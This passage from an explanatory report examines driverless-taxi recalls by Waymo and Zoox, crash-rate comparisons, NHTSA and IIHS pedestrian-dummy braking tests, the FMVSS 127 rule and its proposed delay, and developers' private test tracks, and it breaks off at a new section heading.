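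The word "recall" suggests that owners take their cars to a garage. Waymo and Zoox own their fleets and install new software themselves, sometimes before they file the report:

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | When the fix was in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox: person lying beside the car | May 2025 | 270 | The day before filing |
| Waymo: stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Three weeks before filing |
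| Waymo: flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Only temporary restrictions at filing |
| Waymo: freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | About two weeks after filing |
| Zoox: heavy smoke | July 2026 | 105 | After filing |

The form has a separate field for the cause. Waymo and Zoox left it blank in four of these five reports, and in the fifth, Zoox used it to restate the defect. Readers have to work out the cause from the rest of the report, and often can't tell whether perception or planning failed.

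### A scooter rider on the ground beside a Zoox

On 8 May 2025, an electric scooter rider hit a stopped, empty Zoox taxi in San Francisco and fell right next to it. The taxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox says that a car stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second (about 1 mph) might set off "without continuing to detect" a person lying beside it. Zoox adds that its software is highly unlikely to lose track of someone while the car is in motion. Both statements describe a person the software had detected and then lost, so this was a perception fault.

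Zoox does not explain how the software lost the rider. The rider may have been in a blind spot close to the bodywork, like the woman under the Cruise car, or the software may have stopped tracking the rider too early. A blind spot would explain why the fault occurs only at very low speeds, because a stationary car's sensors keep the same view, but so would a software rule that applies only to stopped cars.

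Zoox suspended its driverless service, changed the software and tested the change in simulation and on vehicles. Thirteen days after the collision, every Zoox vehicle in use on public roads had the new version.

### Smoke at a fire scene

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox taxi drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. The emergency crew put out traffic cones only afterwards. Zoox identified no injuries and found no similar event in its records.

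Zoox says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". This could mean that the software did not detect the smoke, or that it detected the smoke but did not treat it as a reason to stay out. NHTSA uses similar wording in the title of its letter but describes the problem as a failure to detect the smoke, so the letter leaves unclear which fault occurred. The fix is described just as vaguely, as an update that improves the software's existing ability to detect and respond to smoke.

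Smoke is difficult for perception software because it is not a solid obstacle. A developer may train the software to ignore steam from a manhole to reduce phantom objects, but it must still treat thick smoke as a hazard. The taxi might also have missed a firefighter standing in the smoke.

On the day Zoox submitted its report, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, and others had failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. In *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, Shepardson also cites local reports that a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building.

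Morrison called the failure to detect and respond to such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that the scenes are "edge cases", the industry's term for rare and extreme situations. Developers can hardly claim that they could not foresee traffic cones, though they could plausibly say that about some edge cases. Morrison gave no number of incidents, so his letter does not show how common the problem is or which companies have it most.

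### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The fault must therefore lie in what the software did after detecting the water, but Waymo does not explain whether the software underestimated the depth or accepted a known risk. Cameras and lidar can detect the surface of a flood without measuring its depth, so the planning software needs a rule for water of unknown depth. Waymo limits the defect to faster roads, where stopping in a lane is also risky, and the software may have weighed that risk against the risk of driving through the water.

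Waymo had no final software fix when it filed the report. It used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast, flood-prone roads, which narrowed the operational design domain without improving the software. NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing a remedy. The restrictions may have been too narrow. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

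### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's next recall followed 13 events on freeways. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a ramp as closed and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, which is a planning fault, "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone, which is a perception fault. Waymo states that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs, but it repeats the "and/or" for the Bay Area. Waymo may have chosen that wording out of legal caution. It may also have been unable to separate the two faults, because it trains perception and planning together.

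The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them a higher priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. Because Waymo made these changes together, even a complete success would not have shown which fault had mattered.

Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. All the cars ran similar software, so if one mishandled a closure, the next was likely to do the same. The number of events therefore depends partly on how many Waymo cars passed each closure, and the 13 events are weaker evidence of a widespread fault than events at 13 separate closures would be. They also show how quickly one fault can affect many cars in a fleet.

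All the cars had the update by 29 June. In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, banned Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" and noted that the new incidents had happened after Waymo's corrective actions.

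Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). California's ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has said whether the cars failed to recognise the Burlingame closure or recognised it and drove in anyway.

### Stopped school buses

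American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. A car that had correctly stopped for a bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo lists 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions.

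This is the most useful explanation in the five recall reports because Waymo names the change that caused the fault. The car had detected the bus and stopped for it. A feature that had caused no known problem of this kind became dangerous when engineers changed the predictions it relied on. Testing each part separately might therefore not have revealed the fault.

Waymo argues that its cars' sensors were fully working as the cars passed the school buses. Working sensors give some protection, but a bus can hide children who walk out from in front of it. A school district's lawyer wrote that one Waymo car passed a bus "while the student was still in the road" (Michigan Public, 2025).

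Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district still told NHTSA about five more incidents that month. Waymo believed its updated cars behaved better around school buses than human drivers did.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Correcting the prediction software would not have prevented this incident, because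 the car relied on the worker's answer.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The query is still open and is not a finding against Waymo.

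Incidents could have become less frequent after Waymo's software fix even though most of them came after it, because the period after the fix was much longer. Eight weeks passed between the first event that Waymo linked to the fault and the end of the update, and almost 51 weeks passed between the end of the update and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, which included perhaps 36 weeks of school, the rate would have fallen from 2.5 incidents a week to 0.8 per school week. Outsiders cannot calculate the real rates because the total is hidden in the public filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on that document.

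The cars were still passing buses they should have stopped for, though at a lower rate. Waymo's point about citations is weak counterevidence, because a car receives a citation only if someone records the violation and the authorities pursue it.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and the school. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane, went to the front of it, and quickly crossed the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, but about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier it had been in a 15 mph zone.

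This is the same kind of occlusion as in the earlier example of a child behind a parked van. According to Waymo's statement in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. If that is correct, perception worked about as well as it could, and the remaining issue is the car's speed before she appeared.

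The distance a car covers while braking from speed *v₁* to speed *v₂* at a deceleration *a* is:

*d = (v₁² − v₂²) / (2a)*

At 7 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres, and stopping takes 4.1. The car therefore needed about another half a metre, which it would have covered in 0.07 seconds at its original speed. From 15 mph it would have needed only 3.2 metres and would have stopped before reaching her. This holds for any braking rate, provided it is the same in both cases, because braking distance is proportional to the drop in the square of the speed, and 17² − 6² is 253 while 15² is only 225. It also assumes that she would have appeared at the same distance from the car.

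The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Assuming the same braking force, that driver would have started braking about 0.3 seconds later than Waymo's car did. The estimate is plausible for a driver going 17 mph, but a careful driver might have gone more slowly past a queue of cars dropping off children.

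NHTSA is investigating that point. It opened the inquiry on 28 January with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which covers whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. The agency also plans to examine whether Waymo's cars obey speed limits around schools, and what this car did after the impact. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March. Reuters mentioned the NHTSA inquiry again on 9 November without reporting an outcome.

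### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, with no lidar or radar to help in glare or darkness. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions a federal inquiry into how Tesla's self-driving software performs in reduced visibility, but reports no finding. NHTSA also opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless taxi, one day after it launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times.

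An inquiry is not evidence that cars with only cameras hit more pedestrians. Even a finding against Tesla would need careful interpretation, because "reduced visibility" covers conditions that affect sensors differently. Lidar would help most in darkness and glare, and radar in fog. Crashes in privately owned Teslas using driver-assistance software are also only indirect evidence of how a driverless Tesla would perform.

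### Test drivers hurt by sudden braking

Braking for a phantom object rarely makes the news because it usually doesn't cause a collision, but it can still injure the people inside the car. In September 2026, the news site TechCrunch used data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, to report that Waymo's and Zoox's vehicles had injured dozens of test drivers in 2025. According to Engadget's summary of the findings, the drivers suffered sprains and whiplash, most often from sudden braking, and phantom debris was a frequent trigger. Contractors at Zoox also described stops when the software shut down, which would be unrelated to false detections.

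These records include injuries that crash statistics largely miss. If a car brakes hard for debris that does not exist and the driver strains their neck, there may be no collision to report. TechCrunch warned that the data are incomplete because OSHA requires companies to report only some injuries. Without the drivers' working hours, the data also cannot show how often phantom braking hurts someone.

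The injuries help explain why developers don't simply make their software more sensitive. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had added its one-second delay partly because it feared violent braking after false alarms. Such braking endangers a driverless taxi's passengers and the people in the car behind. Engadget also cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who found that automated vehicles often make dangerous stops for harmless roadside objects. NHTSA spent four years investigating phantom braking in Teslas.

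### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Published comparisons suggest that Waymo's taxis are safer than human drivers, and none of these failures shows that driverless taxis in general are more dangerous. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, calculated that Waymo's taxis had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, according to Engadget. Waymo itself claims 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes its claim of "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians".

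The insurers' figure and Waymo's cover different kinds of crash, so they do not contradict each other. The insurers' figure deserves more trust because Waymo did not produce it, but it does not separate pedestrians from other crash victims. Waymo's pedestrian figure is more relevant here, although Waymo has the most to gain from it.

The total number of crashes is a poor measure of safety while a fleet is growing. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymo vehicles in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data showed that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Waymo's record also does not show how safe its competitors are. Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers when the service was introduced in Austin.

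A self-driving system can have a serious fault and still have a low crash rate. None of the 12 school-bus citations involved a collision, so those events did not raise Waymo's crash rate. Waymo began its freeway service only in 2025, so most of its earlier mileage provides little evidence about how its cars handle a closed freeway lane at night.

### Missing causes and missing denominators

The companies hold nearly all the evidence about why their cars failed. In the Tempe case, NTSB investigators could compare Uber's explanation with a record of the software's labels and predicted paths. The recall reports contain no such record, so outsiders cannot check Waymo's account of the school-bus fault, though it is detailed and plausible. Companies also have a reason to attribute a failure to a planning rule that an update has corrected, because that sounds less worrying than a failure to detect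 people.

Recall counts don't measure danger either. Zoox filed its smoke recall after a single event in which nobody was hurt. A company that waited for ten such events, or decided that none was a defect, would have fewer recalls, though its cars might be worse. Large fleets also have more opportunities to discover faults, so comparing Waymo's recalls with those of a company that has a few dozen cars would be unfair.

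Faults per mile is a crude measure for many of these problems. The risk of illegally passing a school bus depends on how many stopped buses the cars meet, and a year of freeway driving may include only a few nights near closed lanes. Waymo could publish how many stopped buses its cars met and how many they passed illegally for each software version before and after the November 2025 update. It could then answer NHTSA's question about the fix directly.

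## Independent track tests with pedestrian dummies

Recall reports rarely show how often cars handled a hazard correctly before one of them failed. On a closed track, testers stage every encounter, so they know how many there were. They can repeat a test with the same car, dummy and speed, change only the lighting or the dummy's clothes, and count the collisions.

Most published tests measure AEB in ordinary cars. Driverless taxi operators do most of their track testing in private. The main independent testers are NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the motorists' club AAA (American Automobile Association) and the European car-rating programme Euro NCAP.

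### How a dummy resembles a person

Testing organizations in Europe and the United States use dummies that meet ISO 19206, a series of international standards for soft test targets. The American rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, adopts an adult dummy the size of an average man and a child dummy the size of a six- or seven-year-old. Both have a head, torso, arms, hands, legs and feet.

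For the camera, the dummy has hair, a face, a long-sleeved black shirt, blue trousers and black shoes. Its skin colour can range from very dark to very light. The ISO standard for pedestrian dummies does not specify skin colour, so NHTSA took the range from the standard for cyclist dummies.

Lidar typically uses near-infrared light, and two fabrics that look equally black can reflect very different amounts of it. NHTSA therefore takes requirements for reflectivity, as well as colour, from the cyclist standard.

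The dummy's "radar cross-section", a measure of how strongly it reflects radio waves, must fall between an upper and a lower limit. These limits approximate the reflection from a real person of the same size when a car approaches from the side or from behind. Some radio waves bounce off the ground on their way to or from the dummy and distort the measurement, so NHTSA switched to a newer procedure that measures from three positions.

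The dummy's legs swing in time with its forward movement, but its arms stay fixed. When a person walks, one leg moves faster than the body while the other is almost still. Radar picks up this mixture of speeds, called the micro-Doppler effect, which a dummy with rigid legs would not produce. Aptiv, a parts supplier, pointed out that real people also move slightly when they stand still, but NHTSA found no agreed standard for imitating this, so its standing dummy is motionless.

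The dummy does not give off body heat either. AAA and several makers of thermal cameras wanted it to, because these cameras can easily tell a warm person from the background at night. NHTSA replied that it did not yet have the research to specify a heated dummy, so a carmaker that adds a thermal camera will probably get little credit for it in these tests.

### Timing the dummy and the car

A low platform carries the dummy across the road, under its own power or pulled by a belt. Testers time the run so that the car would hit the dummy at a chosen point across its front if it didn't brake. They give this point as a percentage of the car's width, measured from the side the dummy comes from. At 25% the dummy has just moved in front of the car, and at 50% it has reached the middle.

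If the dummy has to travel *L* metres to that point, it must set off when the car is this far away:

*D = v_car × L / v_dummy*

For a dummy that walks 4 metres at 5 km/h and a car travelling at 40 km/h, *D* is 32 metres. If the platform starts a tenth of a second late, the dummy is 14 centimetres short of its intended position. On a car 1.8 metres wide, that moves the impact point by about 8% of the car's width.

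The impact point largely determines how difficult the test is. A car doing 60 km/h that can brake at 9 metres per second squared must start braking 0.93 seconds before the expected impact to stop in time. A dummy walking at 5 km/h is then still 0.4 metres outside the car's path if it is heading for the 50% point, or 0.8 metres outside if it is heading for the 25% point. The car can stop in time only if its software predicts that the dummy will keep walking, so the run tests path prediction as well as detection.

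### A child behind parked cars

In one of NHTSA's daylight tests, a child dummy comes out from behind parked cars on the right at 5 km/h, heading for the 50% point. The parked cars are soft targets too.

Testers first leave the car switched on for at least a minute and drive it at 10 km/h or more so the braking system can start up. Several manufacturers wanted NHTSA to copy a United Nations regulation that allows up to 100 km of driving beforehand to initialise the sensors. NHTSA refused because drivers expect safety systems to work soon after they start the car. The brakes must be between 65 and 100°C, and people and equipment in the car may weigh up to 277 kg. Euro NCAP allows 200 kg, and NHTSA does not know whether the difference affects the results.

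The car then approaches at a steady speed, which NHTSA can set anywhere from 10 to 50 km/h. To pass, it must not touch the dummy.

Suppose the car is 1.8 metres wide and the parked cars are 1 metre from its path. The dummy then walks 1.9 metres between coming into view and the impact point, which takes 1.37 seconds. Braking at *a* metres per second squared has to begin *v/(2a)* seconds before impact, and the remainder is the time available to react:

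| Speed | Distance when the child appears | Braking distance at 9 m/s² | Time to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 7.6 m | 1.7 m | 1.06 s |
| 40 km/h | 15.2 m | 6.9 m | 0.75 s |
| 50 km/h | 19.0 m | 10.7 m | 0.60 s |

The Kalman filter in the earlier example took 0.4 seconds to get close to a pedestrian's true walking speed. At 50 km/h, that would leave 0.2 seconds for everything else, including the build-up of brake pressure.

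Testers usually repeat each run a few times. In 2023 research with a stationary dummy car, NHTSA made up to five runs at each speed. Five runs without a collision are weak evidence of reliability, because a car that fails 45% of the time would still get through all five about once in every 20 sets. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 runs without a collision. A few runs can still reveal a serious problem, such as a car that hits the dummy every time.

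### Six cars by day and night

NHTSA also put six cars through its pedestrian tests in 2023. The table gives the highest speed, in km/h, at which each avoided the dummy in eight of the 12 tests:

| Test (top speed) | Nissan Pathfinder | Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Toyota Corolla Hybrid | BMW iX | Ford F-150 Lightning | Mazda CX-90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, 50% point, day (60) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
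| Crossing, 25% point, day (60) | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Crossing, 50% point, night, low beams (60) | 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| From behind parked cars, day (50) | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Standing, night, low beams (55) | 20 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 30 | 55 |
| Standing, night, high beams (55) | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Walking along the road, night, low beams (65) | None | 60 | 65 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
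| Walking along the road, night, high beams (65) | None | 60 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

All six cars could avoid a dummy crossing to the 50% point by day at 60 km/h, but only three could avoid one heading for the 25% point. This fits the calculation above, in which the car must decide earlier in the 25% run, while the dummy is further from the car's path.

Lighting made a large difference in the tests with the standing dummy. With low beams, the Pathfinder's highest successful speed was 20 km/h and the F-150's was 30 km/h, but both succeeded at 55 km/h with high beams. The brakes and the dummy were the same, so the vehicles must have failed to recognise the dummy early enough in dim light. The dummy's unnatural stillness can't be the main cause, because it was just as still under high beams.

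The highest speed at which a car avoids the dummy can overstate its performance. NHTSA reports that some cars hit the dummy at 10 km/h but avoided it at much higher speeds, so a car that avoids it at 60 km/h may still hit it at a lower speed. NHTSA also tested only one model from each of six manufacturers, too few to represent the cars on American roads.

### Reflective clothing at night

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) of IIHS varied the dummy's clothes in tests of three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h (25 mph) while an adult dummy crossed from the near or far side towards the 25% point.

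The dummy wore one of four outfits: plain black, plain white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips around the limbs and joints, where they help human drivers recognise a walking person. Kidd and Spivey tested each outfit with no street lighting, with an average of 10 lux at the crosswalk, and with an average of 20 lux, the official US recommendation. They ran each combination up to three times, stopping early if a car consistently braked well or did not respond.

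Overall, the cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88%, and the Subaru in one of 53 (2%).

The strips that help human drivers made the dummy harder for two of the cars to detect. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the dummy with strips, at any level of lighting, although the Mazda had cut its speed by an average of 84% for plain black clothes at 20 lux. The Honda also did not slow for the reflective jacket, while the Mazda slowed by 53% to 62%. Under street lighting, the Honda slowed for both black and white clothes. The Mazda slowed by an average of only 34% for white clothes, with little change as the lighting increased, so at 20 lux it did much worse with white than with black.

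Weak brakes can't explain these results, because only the clothes and the lighting changed. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that did badly had radar, which works in the dark. Either its radar did not detect the dummy clearly, or its software required confirmation from the camera before braking.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the strips as separate shapes instead of parts of one person. They did not test this explanation, and the bright strips might also have overexposed the camera image. They also point out that road workers usually wear strips on fluorescent fabric, which might preserve the body's outline better than strips on black clothing.

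AAA tested that kind of clothing later in 2025. It dressed an adult dummy in the high-visibility outfit that American roadside-assistance workers wear and drove cars towards it at 25 mph. At night, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car.

Collision rates don't measure the benefit of partial braking. The Mazda hit the dummy slightly more often than the Honda, but it slowed by an average of 41%, compared with 22% for the Honda. Slowing from 40 to 24 km/h removes nearly two-thirds of a car's kinetic energy, which could greatly reduce a pedestrian's injuries.

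### Improvement since 2019

In AAA's 2019 tests, the cars did not avoid the dummy in any night-time run. By 2025 the avoidance rate had risen to 60%, according to Carrier Management (2025). AAA tested newer cars the second time, so the figures reflect the cars on sale in each year.

That is a large improvement, but a car that hits a pedestrian in 40% of night-time runs at 25 mph is still a poor backup for an inattentive driver. IIHS ratings may have encouraged some of the progress. AutoInformed's *High visibility clothing thwarts crash avoidance systems* reports that they now emphasise night-time performance and that carmakers are responding.

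### The American rule and its proposed delay

In May 2024 NHTSA made no-contact tests like these part of a legal requirement, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). Under the original timetable, nearly all new cars and light trucks sold in the United States would have to comply from September 2029. The standard requires vehicles to avoid the dummy in all the test scenarios, by day and night, and to brake automatically for pedestrians at up to 45 mph. NHTSA estimated that the rule, which also covers rear-end crashes, would save at least 362 lives a year.

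A manufacturer could pass the pedestrian tests by making its software brake at the slightest sign of an obstacle. To discourage this, the rule includes two tests in which the car should not brake. In one, the car drives past parked dummy cars and fails if it automatically brakes at more than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. These two tests can catch only software that brakes far too readily. A fault that causes one phantom stop every 1,000 km would almost certainly not appear on the track.

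On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. The public has 60 days to comment on the proposal, although the agency's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, gives the impression that the delay is final. NHTSA cites preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency fears that manufacturers could not certify some vehicles in time and so could not sell them.

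Carmakers object to the rule's content as well as its deadline. In January 2025 their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the following month, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, and the case is still pending. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that the group considers the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology and singles out the requirement to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph.

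The pedestrian tests can evidently be passed, because the Corolla avoided the dummy at the top speed in all 12 in 2023. But a manufacturer has to be confident that every car it sells would pass. If a model had a 95% chance of passing each test, and the results were independent, it would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. The carmakers therefore have a reasonable case for more time, but a weaker one for dropping the pedestrian requirements.

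Safety campaigners oppose the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. But having AEB does not show that a car could comply with the rule. All six cars in NHTSA's 2023 tests had it, and five fell short of the top speed in at least one pedestrian test.

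NHTSA has also delayed adding pedestrian AEB to its star ratings for new cars. It had planned to start with the 2026 model year but postponed the change until 2027 after carmakers complained that test procedures were missing (Shepardson, 2025).

### Whether a dummy is a fair substitute

The dummy crosses upright, in a straight line and at a constant speed. Of the crashes described earlier, the one in Santa Monica, where a girl emerged from behind a large SUV, most resembles a standard test. FMVSS 127 has no test with a person pushing a bicycle, as Elaine Herzberg was, or lying in the road.

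The available dummies also leave out many kinds of people. Disability advocates and others asked NHTSA to include dummies with wheelchairs, walking frames and canes, and the agency replied that these needed more research. Several groups wanted a dummy of a small woman, but NHTSA knew of no specification for one. It considers the adult male and child dummies a reasonable representation of the people cars hit. That is probably fair for height, since most adults fall between the two, but neither dummy represents the outline of someone in a wheelchair.

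Crash records provide a rough check on the track results. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but Kidd and Spivey note that earlier research found no such benefit on unlit roads at night. The dummy tests also show that AEB performs worse in the dark.

Track results apply only to the situations the testers chose, so they do not predict how many crashes AEB will prevent. All six of NHTSA's cars avoided the dummy in the easiest daytime crossing, which is far better than the 27% reduction in crashes. That 27% figure dates from 2022 and so reflects older cars, and real pedestrians may step out later or in front of faster traffic.

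### Whether manufacturers tune their cars to the test

Manufacturers know the dummy's size, clothes, speed and route in advance. Kidd and Spivey warn that the requirements for dummies "may encourage narrow design", meaning software that recognises the standard dummy but copes badly with variations. The Honda and the Mazda ignored the dummy with reflective strips, as one would expect from such software. But a shortage of training images of people in reflective clothing could produce the same results, so they do not prove that anyone designed the software around the test. The Subaru's near-perfect record shows that a car can handle the variations.

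IIHS had earlier told NHTSA that the evidence did not show manufacturers had tuned their systems only to the adult male dummy. That comment was about body size, so it does not conflict with the later warning about clothes.

NHTSA tries to stop carmakers from tuning their systems to the test mainly by leaving some conditions open. It can choose any speed in the range, any cruise control setting, and a road with no lane markings, one line or two. But the dummy always wears the same clothes. Luminar, a lidar maker, objected to this, and NHTSA replied that it did not know enough to specify other clothing objectively. Kidd and Spivey, who published their results eight months after the rule, recommend that testing organisations vary the dummy's clothing.

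A legal standard can't easily include surprise test conditions, because American law requires NHTSA to state its safety standards in objective terms. A ratings body such as IIHS has more freedom and could draw the dummy's outfit at random from a large published set, making it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for one in particular.

### What carries over to driverless taxis

The results from these cars can't be used to estimate how often a driverless taxi would hit the dummy. The three cars in the clothing study relied on cameras, and two also used radar. Darkness should impair detection less in a taxi with lidar, but reflective strips could confuse its camera software in the same way, and Kidd and Spivey's results can't show whether the lidar would compensate.

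The method carries over better, because changing one condition at a time works for any vehicle and the dummies already imitate a person's radar reflection as well as their appearance. The time limits also apply to every car. If a child appears 19 metres ahead of a taxi travelling at 50 km/h, the taxi has the same 0.6 seconds to react as a family car with equally strong brakes.

In tests of automatic emergency braking (AEB), which NHTSA calls "a last second intervention system", testers set the approach speed because the driver would choose it in normal use. An automated driving system (ADS) chooses its own speed, and that choice may matter more than its reaction time. For example, a driverless taxi should sometimes drive slower than 50 km/h beside a row of parked cars, which could hide a child. A test that sets the speed for the ADS therefore leaves out one of the main ways it can protect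 that child.

An ADS may also steer around the dummy instead of braking, which avoids a collision but does not show testers whether the vehicle could have stopped. Zoox warned NHTSA that an ADS might steer around the obstruction in tests under FMVSS 127, which covers light vehicles in general, if the track had no clear lane markings. It asked for two solid lines on every test road, but NHTSA refused because many real roads have faded markings or none.

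## How developers stage rare situations on closed tracks

NHTSA and IIHS test many car models in the same few scenarios, while a driverless-car developer tests its own car in thousands. The developer can also rebuild its track when the car has trouble with something on public roads. Waymo has described its programme in unusual detail, from press tours in 2017 to a technical paper in 2022.

### Castle and other private tracks

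Waymo's best-known track, Castle, occupies part of a former air force base in Merced County, California. It has roundabouts, cul-de-sacs, suburban driveways, a railway crossing and a high-speed road, but almost no buildings. Waymo added a two-lane roundabout after its car had trouble with one in Austin, Texas, according to *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars*, a 2017 magazine article.

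Published figures for Castle's size differ. The Star's *Waymo offers peek at its secluded test bed for self-driving cars* (2017) gives 91 acres, while a 2020 Waymo blog post gives 113. Castle probably grew, since the old base's 1,621 acres left plenty of room to expand and Waymo mentions redesigning the site over the years, though Waymo may also have changed what it counted.

In June 2026 Waymo bought a much larger site. Electrek's *Waymo buys Apple's abandoned self-driving car proving ground for $220M* (2026) describes 5,500 acres in Wittmann, Arizona, with a 115-acre city course, a freeway course and a four-mile oval. The city course alone is about as big as Castle. Chrysler once tested cars at the site, as Vanek reports in *Waymo buys Phoenix-area testing grounds* (2026). Waymo could use the freeway course to stage coned-off lanes like those its cars wrongly entered that spring, but the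 uses it has announced are more general. It plans to test cars without anyone at the wheel, test steering and braking, and train staff.

Other developers have smaller tracks of their own or rent tracks. Nuro (2025) has had its own course in Las Vegas since 2021, where it stages pedestrians crossing from hidden places at night, construction zones and broken traffic signals. Aurora (2020), which develops self-driving trucks, chose half a dozen existing sites. It tested with dummy pedestrians at GoMentum Station in California, at highway speeds on an old naval airstrip, and in winter weather on a racetrack in Pennsylvania.

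### Choosing what to stage

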